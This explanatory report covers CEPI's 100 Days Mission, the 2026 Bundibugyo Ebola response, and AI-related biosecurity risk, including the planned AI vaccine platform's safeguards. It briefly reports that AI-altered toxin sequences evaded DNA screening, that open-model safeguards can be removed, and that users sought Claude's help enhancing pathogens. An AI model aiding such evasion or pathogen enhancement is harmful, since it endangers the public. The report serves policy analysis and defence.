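| 13 September | 121 | Over 7,200 | Over 3,500 | None licensed | CEPI |
| 21 October | 159 | 9,552 | 4,602 | None yet in an efficacy trial | Epicentre |
| 2 December | 201 | 12,550 | 6,209 | One in an efficacy trial | WHO |

The response did not meet the standard of the 100 Days Mission. On day 100 the leading vaccine candidates had only just entered safety trials, and another 99 days passed before one of them entered an efficacy trial.

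A lack of money may have been part of the problem. Lurie and Kelland warned in August that late-stage trials would face "life-threatening delays" unless CEPI raised another $128 million. Another CEPI publication that week put the funding gap at $185 million, according to Peoples Gazette's *Bundibugyo Virus* (2026). Manufacturing looks less likely to have delayed the trial of Oxford's vaccine, since the Serum Institute has made about 620,000 doses.

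### Would a faster vaccine have stopped it?

The counts give a rough upper limit on the deaths a vaccine on day 100 could have prevented. By 26 August, 2,786 people had died. Another 3,423, about 55% of the total, died between then and 2 December. A perfect vaccine given to everyone at once in late August could not have saved more than those 3,423 people, and a real one would have saved fewer, because delivery takes time and some of them were already infected.

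The other 45% of deaths came too early for even a 100-day vaccine. Preventing them would have required earlier detection, better care or other ways of stopping transmission. Hatchett said in June that delayed recognition had brought the outbreak to the brink of a humanitarian crisis.

He also gave the best evidence that a vaccine isn't enough. The 2018–2020 Ebola outbreak struck the same part of the Congo. Officials found it when there were only 26 suspected cases, and they had a safe and effective vaccine for that species of the virus from the first day. They gave more than 300,000 doses. The outbreak still lasted almost two years, infected nearly 3,500 people and killed more than 2,200.

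Hatchett nevertheless says that the vaccine played a critical role in ending that outbreak. The current outbreak in 2026 gives his claim some support, because there is no proven vaccine for it and it has had more than three times as many cases in less than seven months. But it also involves a different virus, and officials found it later, so the vaccine can't be the only reason for the difference.

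Hatchett estimates that more than 100 armed groups operate in eastern Congo. In its December update, WHO said insecurity, poor transport, unreliable phone networks and frightened communities were hampering the response. Health workers were following up 79–84% of contacts each week, against a target of 95%. This also limits vaccination, because a ring can include only the contacts whom health workers find and who agree to take part. Nine days after Tumaini's first dose, the trial had four rings, while the country was confirming about 70 new cases a day.

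Public Citizen, an American advocacy group, puts much of the blame on the United States. In May, it called the outbreak a foreseeable result of the Trump administration's aid decisions and said a US-funded emergency health programme in the affected region had lost its funding in March. The United States had provided more than 70% of foreign aid to the Congo in 2024, so cuts could plausibly have delayed detection, though the timing alone doesn't show that they did.

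CEPI concedes much of the argument about delivery. Lurie and Kelland write that surveillance and contact tracing were "far from robust enough" to support an effective rollout, and that designing vaccines faster is not sufficient. CEPI has put $3.9 million into outbreak data and forecasting for Bundibugyo, a small amount compared with its spending on vaccines. That is reasonable for a vaccine funder, but governments and other agencies must pay for the rest of the work that delivery requires.

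Faster vaccines would still be worth having. Cases have been rising by about 70 a day since late August, so an effective vaccine could save many lives even in 2027. In the first months, though, better detection would probably have saved more lives than faster vaccine development.

### The cost of being ready

CEPI justifies its strategy partly with a forecast that pandemics will cost the world more than $700 billion a year on average. The figure comes from the economists Rachel Glennerster, Christopher Snyder and Brandon Tan, who counted deaths and lost schooling as well as lost output. Any such average depends mainly on rare disasters. For example, a 2% annual chance of a $35 trillion pandemic would average $700 billion a year, and halving the chance would halve the average. There have been too few comparable pandemics to measure that chance precisely.

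CEPI also says that spillovers from animals to people, and reported deaths from outbreaks, are rising by nearly 5% a year. Researchers at the University of Leeds argued in 2024 that better diagnostic tests could explain much of the recorded increase in natural outbreaks. They have a point, since laboratories now identify outbreaks that would once have gone unnoticed.

CEPI's case doesn't depend on the forecast being accurate. Its strategy would cost $3.6 billion over five years, or $720 million a year, about a thousandth of the predicted losses. Even if the forecast were ten times too high, the strategy would only have to prevent 1% of losses to pay for itself. It is harder to tell whether it would prevent that much, since other organisations must also pay for detection and delivery.

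Part of the money CEPI already had was left over from earlier Gates Foundation and Wellcome funding for existing programmes. September's pledges were $106 million from Norway and up to $134 million from the United Kingdom, while Ethiopia committed to continue its support. CEPI then still had to raise about $2.26 billion.

The United States has given CEPI $217 million since 2020, about 6% of all contributions, according to KFF. Congress has continued to set money aside for CEPI, but by August 2026 the Trump administration had provided no regular funding. It did commit $50 million in June, four weeks after the Bundibugyo outbreak was declared, for vaccines and other countermeasures against the virus.

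## AI and engineered pathogens

A fast vaccine would be useful whether an outbreak began naturally or someone caused it. In his June 2026 speech at Imperial College London, Hatchett said that AI was already helping with the Bundibugyo outbreak, for example by analysing epidemiological data. "But the same advances lower barriers to the creation or modification of biological threats," he added.

Hatchett gave no probability and did not explain in detail how AI lowers the barriers to engineering pathogens. Few specialists dispute that it does, but they disagree about how much, who benefits most and what to do about it.

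### What Hatchett has said

In the same speech, Hatchett called the outbreak a "proliferation event", borrowing a term for the spread of weapons and the materials to make them. He meant that hostile groups could easily obtain samples of the virus in eastern Congo. He had worried about this in 2018, and again in 2025, when rebels overran Goma, where Congo's national biomedical research institute has a laboratory. This danger doesn't depend on AI, because the virus already exists in patients and test tubes.

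Hatchett then asked his audience to consider how such words sound to Congolese and Ugandan people. He said outsiders had to include these people in the idea of biosecurity, and care as much about preventing Ebola outbreaks as about stopping them. This matters for contact tracing, which depends on people trusting health workers who may seem to regard their sick relatives as a security threat.

He had raised AI before. CEPI's *Navigating Existential Risks* lists "uncontrollable AI systems", pandemics, climate change and nuclear war among the subjects of a speech he gave in Oslo in September 2024. Later that month he signed the foreword to CEPI's *Biosecurity Strategy* (2024), which discusses "dual use", the problem that a technique for curing disease may also help someone cause it. He wrote that AI and the spread of high-security laboratories would speed up science but increase the risk of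 accidents and misuse. He also warned that limits on scientists would be hard to apply and could slow the 100 Days Mission.

By 2026 he was describing the risk from AI somewhat more bluntly, though he did not always raise it. He did not mention AI in a mid-2026 podcast interview with the US National Foundation for Infectious Diseases (NFID, 2026), where he said that time is the most important asset in an epidemic and that only better surveillance can create it.

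### The Munich simulation

In February 2024 CEPI helped organise an exercise about an AI-engineered virus, held alongside the Munich Security Conference. According to FP Analytics' *Fighting ‘Smart’ Pandemics* (2024), 24 senior leaders from health, security and technology played the parts of governments, international bodies and industry groups.

In the scenario, a respiratory virus appears in Asia in December 2025 and kills a fifth of the people it infects. By July 2026 the world has a vaccine and the crisis is easing. An anarchist group then announces that it made the virus, and intelligence agencies find that the group had recruited disgruntled scientists and used AI.

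Until that announcement, the players mostly discussed vaccines, protective equipment and disinformation. Afterwards they turned to investigating the attack and controlling the technology. The team playing an AI industry coalition wanted companies to regulate themselves, arguing that punitive rules could stifle life-saving work. The team playing the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention pointed out that Africa was suffering from the virus although it had developed neither the virus nor the technology used to make it.

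The participants' most concrete proposal was to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Somebody still has to physically make a pathogen that AI designs, so they wanted suppliers to check what customers were ordering and why. Many companies already did this, but the law did not require it, and a customer could look for a less careful supplier.

The exercise can help show how institutions might react, but not how likely an attack is, because the organisers decided in advance that the attackers would succeed. The same is true of a second Munich exercise, held a year later by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. The virus in that scenario infected more than 850 million people and killed 60 million. NTI's *AIxBio = Big Promise + New Risks* calls this a plausible near-term risk, a judgement based on expert opinion rather than the exercise.

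### Designing vaccines with AI

CEPI has paid for AI-assisted vaccine design for several years. One group it funds, led by Houston Methodist Research Institute, works on immunogens, the molecules in a vaccine that provoke an immune response. There may be more than a billion possible immunogens for each pathogen. *How CEPI and its partners are using AI to prepare* (Jerving, 2024) describes how the researchers use AI to pick out promising candidates and suggest changes that make them more stable. They must then combine the best designs with a vaccine platform and test them in animals and people, which costs far more than the computing.

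CEPI's favourite example is SKYCovione, a COVID-19 vaccine that the South Korean company SK bioscience developed with the University of Washington. It won approval in June 2022. CEPI's *Securing The Pandemic Preparedness Engine* calls it the first computationally designed medical product approved anywhere and the first authorised vaccine developed using AI.

The claim about computational design is safer. Scientists used software to design the protein particle that carries pieces of the coronavirus, but the software mainly calculated how proteins fit together, and the pieces themselves came from the virus. Gavi's *World's first AI‑designed vaccine explained* (2026) makes a similar claim about a University of Cambridge vaccine, calling it the first designed entirely by AI to reach human trials. That vaccine targets a range of coronaviruses and had a modest effect on the immune system in a small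 early trial, according to Geo News' *In a first, 'universal vaccine' designed by AI* (2026).

Neither vaccine is evidence that AI saves time. SKYCovione was approved about a year and a half after Britain authorised the first COVID-19 vaccine. Design took only days in 2020, so AI would have to shorten trials, manufacturing or regulatory work to make a large difference. It could also help by making the first design more likely to succeed.

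A shortage of data also limits AI models. Researchers have plenty of data on coronaviruses but little on Nipah, for instance, and a model trained on little data will make poorer suggestions. In March 2024 CEPI's acting research director, In-Kyu Yoon, told Jerving that with luck researchers might be able, within two years, to produce a vaccine in 100 days. They still could not do so when the Bundibugyo outbreak came just over two years later.

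### The Pandemic Preparedness Engine

CEPI wants to bring this work together in the Pandemic Preparedness Engine (PPX), a planned system of AI tools and shared data. Its biosecurity director, Andrew Hebbeler, describes it as "a kind of ChatGPT for vaccine developers". Wahome, in *Building a global AI platform for pandemic preparedness*, sets out roughly how it should work:

1. Researchers, companies and public agencies contribute data. These include virus sequences, models of how diseases spread, results from animal studies and human trials, safety reports and regulatory documents. CEPI will start with hundreds of studies on high-risk virus families.
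2. When a new virus appears, the PPX searches the data and estimates whether the virus could cause a pandemic.
3. It proposes targets and designs for a vaccine, within minutes or days instead of months.
4. Users can ask further questions, such as how the virus might spread or which manufacturing process would be fastest.

The system is also meant to plan and carry out multi-step tasks on its own. Its users would include researchers, public health officials, vaccine manufacturers, and the people who supply its data and tools.

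The PPX would be dual-use too. A Google DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that what AI uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon" (Chivers, 2026, *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*). CEPI therefore plans several layers of protection (Carter and Olsen, *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine*).

The main safeguard is managed access, which means giving a powerful tool or dataset only to vetted users. CEPI would divide the PPX into tiers by how much harm each part could do, with stricter checks for access to the riskier parts. Users who needed full access would also sign legal agreements. A federated data system would normally leave data with the organisations that hold them instead of copying everything into one place, so a single break-in would expose less. CEPI also plans ordinary cybersecurity and an AI "biosecurity agent" that would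 monitor use of the system and flag suspicious activity.

Checks on users can't stop everyone. The FBI's chief suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks, Bruce Ivins, was a leading anthrax scientist at an American biodefence laboratory and would presumably have passed them. Monitoring after approval is therefore at least as important as approval, but it is the least proven part of the plan. CEPI has commissioned the research organisation RAND to work out how someone might misuse the PPX. Carter and Olsen write that technical development is only beginning, so nobody can yet test whether these protections work.

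### How likely is an engineered pandemic?

Wiblin (2026) interviewed one of the most worried specialists, Richard Moulange, then at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Moulange put the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic in 2026 at 1–2% and expected it to rise. Even if the annual chance stayed at 2%, the chance of at least one such pandemic during CEPI's five-year strategy would be nearly 10%.

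His estimate is close to those in a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% once AI matched expert virologists on a hard laboratory troubleshooting test. The specialists expected mandatory DNA screening and strong controls on AI models to bring the risk back down to about 0.4%. These are informed guesses, because there are no past attacks of this kind to count.

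Specialists who share this concern want governments to act. In *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official* (2026), Raj Panjabi says voluntary safeguards are not enough and calls for clear triggers for action before a crisis. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) makes recommendations on general AI models, specialised biological tools, biological data and DNA synthesis. *Biosecurity Strategy* (Scharfman and Strahle, 2026) argues that AI helps attackers faster than defenders, because software improves quickly while defenders have to build physical infrastructure.

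Other experts have long answered that the main obstacle is practical skill in working with viruses, rather than knowledge. This skill, often called tacit knowledge, normally takes years in a laboratory to learn. Ashish Jha, who led the White House response to COVID-19, agrees that there are many barriers. But so many people now work in the field that he doubts they will all fail to overcome those barriers in the next five years, according to Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026).

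The Imperial College epidemiologist Neil Ferguson holds that natural hazards "remain more likely than manmade threats". But he adds in *The emerging risk of manmade pathogens* that the manmade threat is rising and that a technically competent individual could already do great harm.

Ferguson and Moulange can both be right. Major respiratory pandemics occurred in 1918, 1957, 1968, 2009 and 2020, or about one every 20 years. That suggests a yearly chance of around 5%, well above Moulange's 1–2%, though scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19. The comparison should also include accidents, because the 1977 flu pandemic, which killed about 700,000 people, probably came from a laboratory leak or a failed vaccine trial, according to FP Analytics.

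### Who gets the most help from AI

The tacit knowledge argument has become weaker since 2024, when FP Analytics concluded that chatbots offered little that people couldn't find elsewhere. In 2025 SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and its partners published the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to work out why an experiment has gone wrong. Virologists wrote the questions, many of which include a photograph. Test-takers get credit for a question only if they pick out every correct statement from a list.

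According to Moulange, experts answering questions in their own specialities scored 22%. Teams of experts scored about 40% and the best AI model about 45%. These scores are strong evidence that AI can give expert advice, but the test can't show whether a beginner could follow that advice.

In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of harmless tasks similar to those in virology. Of the 77 people who could use AI models and the internet, 4 completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 who could use only the internet.

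The group with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. Pooling these tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from about a quarter less likely to more than twice as likely. The trial therefore rules out a dramatic effect from the models of mid-2025, though they may still have been useful.

AI seems to help people with training more than people without it. Anthropic has repeatedly measured how much its models help biologists with PhDs on tasks relevant to weapons. Moulange says that Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped them little, Claude 4 Opus helped meaningfully, and Claude 4.5 Opus brought them close to a danger threshold that Anthropic had set beforehand. He compares this to programming, where AI helps experienced engineers more than complete beginners.

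These models are now old. Scharfman and Strahle write that AI outperforms experts at laboratory troubleshooting, citing SecureBio's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to Kaelber's *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that five users had hidden their countries while asking Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. This is evidence that some people are trying to misuse AI, but it doesn't show that anyone came close to making a weapon.

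Hatchett's claim about lower barriers is therefore well supported for trained people but less so for novices. The weaker evidence for novices is only partly reassuring, because trained people were always more likely to succeed.

It also affects which controls make sense. Companies can refuse dangerous requests to their own models, but Moulange says that most specialised biological tools are already free to download, and that users can remove the safeguards from open models. DNA screening applies whichever model somebody used, but researchers showed in 2025 that AI-altered versions of known toxins could get past the screening software. Suppliers then updated the software, and it caught most of them. Pharma Manufacturing's *AI seen as key to success of CEPI’s regional vaccine manufacturing strategy* (2026) quotes Trevor Mundel of the Gates Foundation calling this sort of contest a "cat and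 mouse game".

### A 100-day vaccine against a deliberate release

CEPI argues that being able to make a vaccine in 100 days would help against natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks, and that defence officials have been slow to recognise this. Sania Nishtar, who runs Gavi, similarly writes in its *Preparing for AI-Enabled Bioweapons* (2026) that a pathogen's origin may be irrelevant to public health, because the task is to detect it and respond.

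That is right about the tools but understates how much harder a deliberate release could be. If cases doubled every five days, for example, they would double 20 times in 100 days, turning one case into about a million. An outbreak that started with 100 infections instead of one would reach any given size about 33 days sooner, using up a third of the 100 days. Any spread before detection would use up more.

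If early non-pharmaceutical interventions lengthened the doubling time to 20 days, cases would grow only 32-fold in 100 days. The benefit of a 100-day vaccine would thus depend on the early community action that Hatchett has recommended since 2006.

An attacker could also look for gaps in the preparations. CEPI's deputy chief executive, Aurélia Nguyen, told Devex that a fully funded strategy could cover more than three-quarters of the threats that may emerge. That would be excellent coverage against natural outbreaks, but less reassuring against an attacker who chose a virus because CEPI hadn't prepared for it.

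Moulange therefore puts more weight on defences that don't require knowing the virus in advance. He wants governments to look for unfamiliar genetic sequences in wastewater, make indoor air safer, stock protective equipment and give key workers vaccines that cover whole virus families. Some money is going into this area. In October 2026 Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with up to £300 million from the government and companies, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

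Ferguson adds that the ability to trace an engineered pathogen to its maker would deter attacks. The technology still needs improvement. In a 2018 study that FP Analytics describes, an AI system choosing from 2,230 laboratories identified the correct source of a piece of engineered DNA 48% of the time. A secret group would probably not be in such a database.

### Who counts as a trusted user?

CEPI promises that responsible scientists will be able to use its AI tools whether they work in South Korea, Rwanda or the United States (Cherian and Hebbeler, *Responsibly unleashing artificial intelligence in pandemic preparedness*). Managed access makes that promise harder to keep, because somebody has to decide which scientists are responsible.

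CEPI and the WHO's African office held a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026. Carter and Olsen report that participants wanted decisions about who counts as a trusted user or a legitimate institution to take account of local context. They also asked for oversight by representative, transparent and trusted bodies.

People at famous institutions in rich countries are the easiest to vet. Moulange suggests that schemes for giving defenders early access to AI models could rely on existing security clearances, such as Britain's Counter Terrorist Check. That would be quick for a British government scientist but probably impossible for a virologist in Kinshasa, who might need the model sooner.

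Unfair access could weaken the PPX as well. The system needs data from the countries where new viruses appear, and those countries can refuse to share it. Indonesia stopped sharing its H5N1 flu samples with the WHO system around the start of 2007, because companies could use them to develop vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. A federated system may help by leaving data under local control, and CEPI plans regional computing hubs so that users don't depend on a few rich countries. But the hubs will be little use to scientists who can't get approval to run the software.

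The two aims can probably coexist if CEPI restricts only what is both dangerous and hard to get elsewhere. Restricting a tool that anyone can download would burden legitimate users and barely slow someone who wanted to misuse it. Most people responding to an outbreak would need forecasts, trial plans or a finished vaccine design, which are generally less risky than unrestricted design tools. CEPI has said it will set clear criteria in advance for people who need the riskiest parts. It should also vet these people before an emergency, because a six-week check would use up almost half of the 100 days, and let them appeal if they are refused.
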